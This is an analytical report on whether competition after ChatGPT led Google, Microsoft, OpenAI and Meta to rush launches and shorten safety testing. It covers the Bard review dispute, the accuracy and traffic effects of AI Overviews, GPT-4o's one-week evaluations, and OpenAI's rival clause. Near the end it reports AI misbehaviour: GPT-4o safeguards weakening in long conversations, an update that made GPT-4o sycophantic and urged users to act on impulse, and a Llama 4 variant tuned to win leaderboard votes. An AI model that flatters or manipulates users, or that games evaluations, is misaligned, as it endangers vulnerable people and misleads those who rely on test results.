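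Google scored products on their readiness in areas such as child safety and fairness, its term for reducing bias. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for applying the company's AI principles, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. She said child safety still had to score 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness.

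Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, asked the council that reviewed sensitive technology to fast-track AI projects and told its members that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. This account comes from a recording of Gennai that The New York Times reviewed for an April 2023 article, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some executives at the meeting said they would maintain their safety standards.

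In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some members of the public on March 21, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

Gennai disputed part of this. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. She also said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in their document and added risks to it. She then passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought that its checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

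Both sides agree that the reviewers did not think Bard was ready and that senior leaders who knew about the risks released it. They disagree about whether Gennai weakened the warning before it reached those leaders, which only the different versions of the document could settle. Employees told Bloomberg that executives expected the public to forgive the faults of anything labeled an "experiment", and Gennai said reviewers had no say over the launch because Bard had that label.

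Google's case is the clearest evidence from this period that a rival's product changed how a company handled safety. After ChatGPT appeared, executives became more willing to take risks, said so in meetings, and then released a product over their reviewers' objections. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Google's responsible AI team lost at least three people in January, but the company was cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time. Two employees also said that most ethics reviews had been close to voluntary, so there was not always a strict process to weaken.

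### Messages inside Microsoft

Microsoft's documents suggest that its push into AI began before ChatGPT's release. Around May 2022, half a year before the release, ethicists and other employees were writing about the dangers of a planned chatbot. They feared that the technology would flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Nadella told every product team to adopt AI that summer. In October, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team, which advised product leaders on responsible design, to other groups. ChatGPT cannot have caused these decisions, though competition with Google may have.

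The remaining members of the team joined daily meetings with the Bing group as it hurried to launch. They later recorded concerns that people might depend too heavily on the chatbot or mistake it for a person, because it called itself "I" and used emojis. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines.

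That same month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". He sent the email after Bing Chat's launch, so it shows how at least one senior manager thought about the products that followed but does not explain the decision to launch Bing Chat.

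Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that six years of work on ethics had allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". She said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Some ethics experts had complained that they could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its models, but Crampton said key people had access to it.

### What the launches achieved

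Schillace's prediction about going first did not come true for Bing. Bing had passed 100 million daily users by March 2023, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, but its share of searches hardly changed. Statcounter put that share at about 3.4% a year after the launch and about 4% in 2025. Those figures count visits that search engines send to websites, so they miss conversations that end without a click. Even so, Microsoft gained roughly one point. By Microsoft's own estimate, that would be worth about $2 billion a year if advertising revenue grew in proportion, a useful sum for Microsoft and a small loss for Google.

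In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors had worked, with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, took charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind. The group developed the Gemini models, and Google renamed Bard after them in February 2024.

Microsoft had risked little by trying out the technology in Bing, which had few users to lose, and it turned increasingly to products other than search. Hood had told investors in February 2023 that the company did not need to predict whether its AI income would come from advertising, subscriptions or cloud computing, because all its products used the same infrastructure. In November 2023 Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, the name it was also giving to its paid assistants for Word, Excel and other office programs.

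Microsoft also reduced its dependence on OpenAI. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, to run its consumer AI business, including Bing and Copilot. In August 2025 his group began publicly testing MAI-1-preview, a language model that Microsoft had trained itself. The following month Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its office version of Copilot. A new agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, on its own or with other partners. At the start of 2026, Microsoft still used OpenAI's models in many of its products but was building models that could replace them.

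## Generated answers inside Google Search (2023–2026)

Google changed its search page more gradually than Microsoft had changed Bing. It announced an opt-in test of generated answers in May 2023, launched them to the American public in May 2024, opened a conversational version to all American users in May 2025 and redesigned its search box in May 2026. All four steps came in May because Google announced them at I/O, its yearly developer conference, but rivals could still influence what it chose to have ready by then.

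### How AI search answers a question

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". AI search answers that question in several steps and can fail at any of them.

The system first determines whether to write an answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google's systems have high confidence in its quality. An overview is likely for an open question about weeds, but not for a search for a football team's name.

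A language model then turns the question into several related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, one search might be "remove weeds without chemicals", and others might cover the most effective herbicides or ways to keep weeds from coming back. The model has to infer what the person needs. If they sowed the lawn last month, a search for the best herbicides could lead to harmful advice, because many weedkillers also damage young grass.

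Google's ranking systems then retrieve pages from its index for each of these searches. They can find plenty of good advice about weeds, along with sales copy and forum posts that recommend table salt, which also kills the grass. For an unusual question, they may find almost nothing reliable.

The model writes an answer from the retrieved pages. It may combine details that do not belong together, such as one product's name and another's dose, or leave out a condition such as "only on established grass". It may also add a claim that none of the pages contains.

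Finally, the system attaches links to pages that are supposed to support the text. A linked page can be about lawns without supporting the sentence beside the link. Readers may not notice, and *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral et al., 2026) found that references made people trust AI search results significantly more.

### The opt-in test and the public launch

In 2023, Google tested the Search Generative Experience, which placed a generated answer above the links for people who signed up. The test was clearly linked to ChatGPT, since Google's code red had aimed to have new AI products ready for the conference that May. But Google had already demonstrated the idea internally in early 2022, so ChatGPT probably sped up an existing project.

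Perplexity, a San Francisco start-up, had opened a search engine in December 2022 that answered queries with a short text and numbered links to its sources instead of a list of pages. It had no search advertising to protect, much like the newcomer in Arrow's comparison. Perplexity's influence on Google is harder to show. When Google explained its own feature, it contrasted the feature with "chatbots and other LLM products" and did not mention Perplexity.

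In mid-May 2024 Google renamed the feature AI Overviews and began showing it to people across the United States without asking them to sign up. Google expected it to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that generated answers seemed to appear less often than in the test, which it had called "scarily sufficient".

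Google had tested the feature for a year and then used it more sparingly, which does not look like panic. OpenAI did not yet have a search product. Competition may still have mattered, but the main evidence at this step is that Microsoft and Perplexity already offered something similar.

### Rocks and glue

Within days, people were sharing absurd overviews. One gave advice on how many rocks to eat, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post published later that month, Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, explained what had gone wrong.

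Almost nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the answer became famous, and few serious pages discussed the question. Google calls this shortage of content a data void. A satirical article did discuss it, and a geological software company had republished the article on its website. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum, where Google's systems had picked up sarcastic or mischievous posts. In a few other cases, the model had misinterpreted a page.

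Reid wrote that overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or make things up, as other language models might. The rocks and glue answers were consistent with this claim, since the model repeated what it had found. Google instead had to repair earlier steps, where the system failed to filter out a nonsensical question or retrieved a joke as if it were advice.

Google made more than a dozen changes to its AI-generated overviews. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries and limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead people. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened its rules for health questions.

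Google also said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant. It said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong. On accuracy, Google said only that overviews did about as well as featured snippets, the short extracts it had long shown above its results.

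Google had tested the feature on a share of real searches and asked people to try to break it. Reid wrote that there was still "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Microsoft's executives had said something similar about Bing Chat.

### ChatGPT Search and AI Mode

OpenAI entered the search market directly on October 31, 2024, with ChatGPT Search. The chatbot searches the web when a question seems to need it or when the user asks, then writes an answer with links. A person could ask about weeds in a lawn, mention that a dog uses the lawn, and then request a shopping list, all in one conversation. OpenAI offered it first to paying subscribers, and by February 2025 anyone could use it without an account.

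ChatGPT sends relatively few people to other websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found a referral in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, according to Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

In March 2025, four months after ChatGPT Search appeared, Google began testing AI Mode with subscribers to one of its paid plans. It opened AI Mode to all American users on May 20 and to more than 40 other countries in October, PPC Land reported. AI Mode resembles ChatGPT Search more closely than AI Overviews do, because it uses earlier questions as context. Someone who has asked about lawn weeds can then type "which of these are safe for dogs?"

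For each question, AI Mode runs many searches at once and can draw on Google's shopping data. Google used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs, to train its model to favor accurate statements that the retrieved material supports. The company acknowledged that AI Mode could still present false information confidently, lose track of a conversation, or carry over context that the user meant to leave behind. It might also give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?"

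Google said it introduced AI Mode because "power users" wanted generated answers for more of their searches. The timing and the design's similarity to ChatGPT suggest, but do not prove, that Google was also responding to ChatGPT.

The evidence is stronger for the redesign of May 2026. Google overhauled its search box to better handle the longer, more complicated queries that people bring to chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026). The new box expands to fit a long question and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs, as Google's *A new era for AI Search* explains. Users can now ask a follow-up question from an overview and continue in AI Mode.

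AI Mode had already passed one billion monthly users when Google announced the redesign, so the new box cannot explain that growth. Pichai said in Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. AI Mode probably got much of its audience from being on a page that billions of people already used, an advantage OpenAI and Perplexity lacked. The monthly figures do not show how often people came back.

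### How accurate the answers are

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to break the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 4.1%, a page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted with one another, and for another 7.0% the researchers found no mention of the claim.

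One overview stated that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, although the sources described a flyby, and another that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site none of the cited pages mentioned. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so at these rates one or two would lack support.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The researchers also left out videos and social media posts, although YouTube was the most frequently cited site, so some of the missing support may have been in those sources. The 4.1% figure is therefore more reliable. When people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

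Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether an overview represented it correctly. Google's 2024 fixes dealt largely with bad pages and questions that should not have been answered, so they would do less to prevent a model from misreporting a good page.

Researchers disagree about whether AI search cites more credible sources than traditional search. Aral and colleagues compared results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews had an average credibility of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for ordinary first-page results. Their study is newer and uses a finer scale, but it covers only US searches, and the scale had no score for about half of the ordinary results.

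Nearly 30% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Query fan-out may explain this, since a page that ranks well for "remove weeds without chemicals" may rank poorly for the original question about the lawn.

### What happens to clicks

If an overview uses advice from a gardening website, a reader may never visit the site. The site then loses a chance to show that reader advertisements or sell them a subscription.

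In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults. They made nearly 70,000 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI overview. When a results page had an overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on only 1%. When it had no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

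Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, caution that these observations cannot show that overviews caused the difference. Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions, and people who type those might click less anyway. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but they could not adjust for some other factors, such as how easy a question was to answer.

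Pew also collected the results pages in April, after the browsing had ended, so it may have recorded some overviews that people never saw and missed others that they did see. Such random errors would usually make the measured difference too small.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by running an experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google's pages unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed every overview and moved the results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

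About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not see it, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. It also raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overview caused the difference.

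Agarwal and Sen later revised their estimate of the fall to 39.8%. Liu reports that a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

Those percentages apply only to searches with an overview. Across all searches in the first experiment, the loss is about 0.1 clicks per search, or roughly 15%. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often. Liu reports that the analytics firm Similarweb found overviews on 43% of American searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Xu and colleagues saw them on only 13.7% of their trending queries, but half of those queries were about sports and few were questions.

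Almost all the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, but Google chooses the position, so those searches may have differed in other ways. Clicks on advertisements were about 0.02 per search with or without an overview, although the experiment could have missed a small change. Overviews therefore took visits from other websites without measurably reducing clicks on Google's own advertisements, which was reassuring for a company worried about cannibalisation.

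The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode for every search. They clicked through to websites even less often, but many dropped out or bypassed the extension, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated how AI Overviews affected traffic to Wikipedia. Google released AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024 but did not show them by default in Germany or France that year. The researchers therefore compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French from December 2023 to December 2024.

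Search engines sent the average English Wikipedia article 4,222 visits a month before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3% as many. Visits to its German counterpart went from 624 to 557, or 89.2% as many. English articles therefore had 5.45% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend, and the comparison with French gives 4.82%. In total, English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the study put the fall at about 15%, which some later papers still quote.

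Many of those readers never saw an overview, which helps explain why the effect is smaller than in the experiment. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The fall among American readers would have been about 12% to 14% if overviews had affected nobody elsewhere, but it was probably smaller because Google also launched them in Britain, India and other countries that August. The comparison also assumes that nothing else drew English readers away faster than German or French ones. Faster adoption of ChatGPT among English speakers, for example, could account for some of the fall.

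Reddit, a network of discussion forums, seems to have gained from AI overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares its ordinary communities with its adult ones, which Google does not allow overviews to cite. After overviews expanded abroad in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The effect was larger in communities where people discussed personal experience. An overview can name the capital of France, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion. After AI Mode let people ask follow-up questions, the extra gain in those communities largely disappeared.

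Comments don't measure visits, and Reddit is among the sites that AI Overviews cite most, so a gardening website could not expect the same benefit. Some publishers have reported much larger losses than Wikipedia's. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google launched AI Overviews to the public in the last of those three years, so they cannot explain the whole fall.

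### Google's reply

Google argues that the remaining clicks are more valuable. John Mueller, who advises website owners for the company, wrote that visitors from results pages with an overview were "more likely to spend more time on the site", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google shares 8 ways to be successful with AI Search experiences*. Google has also said that people who use overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results.

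The experiment supports none of these claims. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people with and without overviews in how long they stayed on the websites they visited or how quickly they left. People with overviews also did not search more often or rate their searches as better or easier. These results cover two weeks on desktop computers, so they do not rule out a slower change in habits.

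Google also said in 2024 that links inside overviews attracted more clicks than ordinary results. That could be true even if websites lose visits overall. For example, a gardening site that used to rank tenth might gain from a link in the overview while the nine sites above it lose more. In the experiment, links inside overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. Website owners could not check Google's claim at the time because the company would not separate those clicks in the data it gave them. Google has since added a report on how sites perform in its generative features.

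### Websites that could leave

Until 2026, a website could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or by giving up the short descriptions under its links, which help attract clicks. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from generated answers without a penalty in search. Google created a setting for this and made it available to websites worldwide on August 31.

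Liu studied whether websites used the setting. Only a site's owner can see it, so Liu looked for sites that disappeared from overviews but kept their place in the ordinary results. Liu focused on sites that already blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI developers, because their owners seemed most likely to object. After a week, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of 14,871 such sites. By mid-November, there was still no sign that sites were leaving overviews.

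A gardening site that leaves gives up its link and does not get its lost clicks back, because Google can write the same advice about weeds from other pages. Publishers might gain if they all withdrew, but each has a reason to stay as long as the others do. The right to leave could still help a publisher that Google would find hard to replace, because that publisher can now threaten to withdraw unless Google pays. Liu cites trade press reports from September 2026 that Google was already paying about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributed to an AI answer.

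## Shorter safety tests and late safety reports (2024–2025)

Between the spring of 2024 and the end of 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google and Meta of cutting corners to keep up with one another, mostly by running short safety tests or publishing safety reports late. Each accusation requires evidence that a rival caused the decision, since a company may also hurry because its investors are impatient, or shorten a test because it has found a quicker one.

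The best evidence that a company acted because of a rival is its own admission, especially an embarrassing one. An internal document from the time, such as the memo about Google's code red, is the next best. Testimony from employees is weaker because they may have seen only part of the decision or hold a grudge, though it is more convincing when several of them agree. Closeness in time to a rival's release is the weakest evidence because large AI companies announce something almost every week.

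Even good evidence may support only part of an accusation that competition shortened safety tests. A company can change a release date because of a rival without affecting the tests, and it can shorten tests to meet a deadline that no rival influenced.

### GPT-4o and its week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's I/O conference. The launch was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for safety. Under it, OpenAI rated a model's dangers, such as its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release the model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

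In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed these evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A member of the team that ran the evaluations acknowledged to the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. Afterwards, he said, the team told itself, "Let's not do it again." Because the team had expected the problem, he and the company's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities,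 at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisers who would review the results that they would have little time.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. Because the company itself conceded this, there is little doubt that the launch date determined how long the evaluations could take.

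Other testing had started much earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published on August 8, 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers tested versions of the model from early March to late June. So they had about ten weeks before the launch, though they spent part of that time on unfinished versions.

Nobody quoted in the Post's article said that Google was the reason for the date. That claim comes from a lawsuit.

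### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether the company had rushed out a dangerous product to win the AI race.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. They also allege that he personally overruled employees who wanted more time for red teaming. If both allegations are true, OpenAI shortened its tests because it moved the launch in response to Google. But the lawyers identify no witness or document for either allegation. They attribute the claim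 about one week of testing to "reports", and several of their quotations appeared in the Post.

Lawyers for other families made the same allegations in November 2025, as did lawyers in a later suit over the death of a 24-year-old woman, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

Google had announced the date of its conference in March, so OpenAI could have picked the day before simply to draw attention away from it. Choosing May 13 over May 20 for publicity would have shortened testing by a week at most. Moving the launch forward by several months would have shortened it far more, but only the lawsuits offer any support for the claim that this happened.

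OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family's original complaint had quoted his chats selectively, but the company did not discuss how it had tested GPT-4o. Edelson objected that OpenAI's response ignored the evidence that it had rushed the model to market, Radio Royal reported.

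The complaint also gives a reason to doubt that more time for the same tests would have been enough. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published new test results for GPT-4o. The older model had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question and answer, but it scored 73.5% when the test was a conversation with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions.

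On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, where Bing Chat had also gone wrong. The week of tests that the Post described dealt with catastrophic risks, so even longer tests might not have covered conversations with distressed teenagers.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against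 OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Such lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, which could show why OpenAI chose May 13.

### DeepSeek and the promise of earlier releases

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's best public model of that kind, and anyone could download it. A week later, DeepSeek's app led Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In posts on X that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would respond by releasing some products earlier ("we will pull up some releases").

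He did not say which ones. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on January 31. DeepSeek's R1 cannot explain that date, because Altman had written on January 17, three days before R1 came out, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would arrive in about two weeks.

A better candidate is deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI launched it on February 2 and published its system card 23 days later. The delay fits a hurried launch, but it fits equally well if OpenAI had always planned to launch in February and was slow to finish the card.

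Altman's statement also reveals less than an admission would. He promised faster releases but said nothing about testing, and the promise was a good way to reassure investors, who had just begun to doubt that American AI companies could keep their lead.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had that same week called the global race toward artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble." Adler had left OpenAI before R1 appeared, so he had not seen the company's response to it from the inside.

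### From months to days

In April, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models (article reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Eight people familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough. Some testers got less than a week with o3, a more capable successor to o1, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. People familiar with the matter attributed the change to "competitive pressures".

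This is the strongest evidence from the period that rivals affected the length of safety tests, because people who knew the process said competition was the cause. But those people were anonymous, and Criddle did not cite an internal document.

The six months of testing for GPT-4 and the less than a week for o3 are hard to compare directly. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and its testers had to work out what to look for. By the time of o3, OpenAI had already tested two models of the same kind. The public was also using an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before the six months were over. The one week for GPT-4o is a different measure, the time OpenAI's own team took to run a particular set of evaluations.

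OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, because a program can run thousands of questions through a model overnight and repeat them for every new version. But the tests cover only questions that somebody has thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with a few days would probably miss such a capability unless they already suspected it.

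OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models to test for misuse, which means training them further on specialized material, such as virology data, to see how much they could help a determined criminal. The work is expensive because it requires experts, new datasets and computing power. OpenAI had done it only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and automation doesn't explain why it did so little. Adler said that if the company was not keeping its commitment, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that it was open in its reports about the methods it used.

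Criddle also found that OpenAI had tested "checkpoints", or earlier versions of a model, and then improved the model before release. One former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. If so, testing them was a sensible way to save time. But this approach requires OpenAI to recognize which changes are small, and it misjudged one later that month.

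OpenAI released o3 on April 16, five days after the article appeared. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort might have drawn out stronger performance. Unlike most of Criddle's sources, METR complained under its own name, though it did not attribute the short testing time to competition.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

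On April 15, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The company wrote that it might reduce its own safeguards if another developer released a frontier model with high or critical capability in a dangerous area and without comparable protection. It set these conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
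- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get detailed help with a dangerous virus from a rival's model, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents less harm than it used to, while still inconveniencing honest biologists. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable or harder to use. It is also weaker because hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT, including some who would never have looked for the rival's product.

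OpenAI described the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but it still allows large cuts to safeguards. If a company's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and its rival's rate 2, the company could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore more important, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

The clause shows that OpenAI was willing to let a rival's conduct affect its safeguards, but not that any safeguard changed. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, so outsiders would have an announcement to examine, which they lack when a company tests for fewer days. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it changed its own policy in 2026.

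OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company said it would deal with them through its terms of service instead of testing each model for them before release. This change did not depend on what any rival did.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

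Within days of the launch, however, Google had opened the experimental model to all users of the free Gemini app. It had also labeled Bard experimental in 2023. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a similar international commitment it had made in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Several other launches from the same period help to put the delay in context:

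| Product | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No separate report | n/a |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | None |

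Competition doesn't seem to be the main cause of late reports, since GPT-4.5 and o3 didn't have them even though OpenAI launched both in the months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. OpenAI (2025) dated the GPT-4.5 card the same day as the release. How a company classified the product seems to explain more. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI at first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published the card on the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern, since it was a flagship product for a mass audience and had the longest gap between launch and report. Six launches are also too few to establish a trend.

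A company may have tested a model on time even if it published the safety report late. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said the model rated no higher than medium in any risk category. But it didn't publish the report until 12 weeks later, and outsiders had to trust that claim in the meantime, while millions of people started using the model.

No statement, document or witness connects Google's delay to a particular rival. Google was releasing models faster than it had a year earlier, and competition is a likely reason. But writing up results that Google said it already had would not obviously have delayed the launch, so it seems more likely that the card was missing because Google gave it low priority than because Google was rushing to release the model.

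### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta's case concerns how it presented a model rather than how it tested one for danger. Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and it ranks models by these votes.

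Meta had entered an experimental version of Maverick on the leaderboard, different from the one people could download. It was tuned for conversation and tended to give long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. When LMArena later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena tightened its rules and said the company should have made the difference clearer. Meta said it often experimented with custom versions, and denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

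Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results. Leaderboards compare rival models, so Meta had a clear competitive motive for wanting a high rank. But there is no sign that competition led Meta to release the model earlier. The Information had reported that Meta postponed it because it was doing poorly on technical benchmarks.

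The episode shows a risk of tuning a model to win votes. People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or flattering, even if a plainer one would serve them better. OpenAI had the same problem three weeks later with a model that hundreds of millions of people used.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to all GPT-4o users that made the model noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

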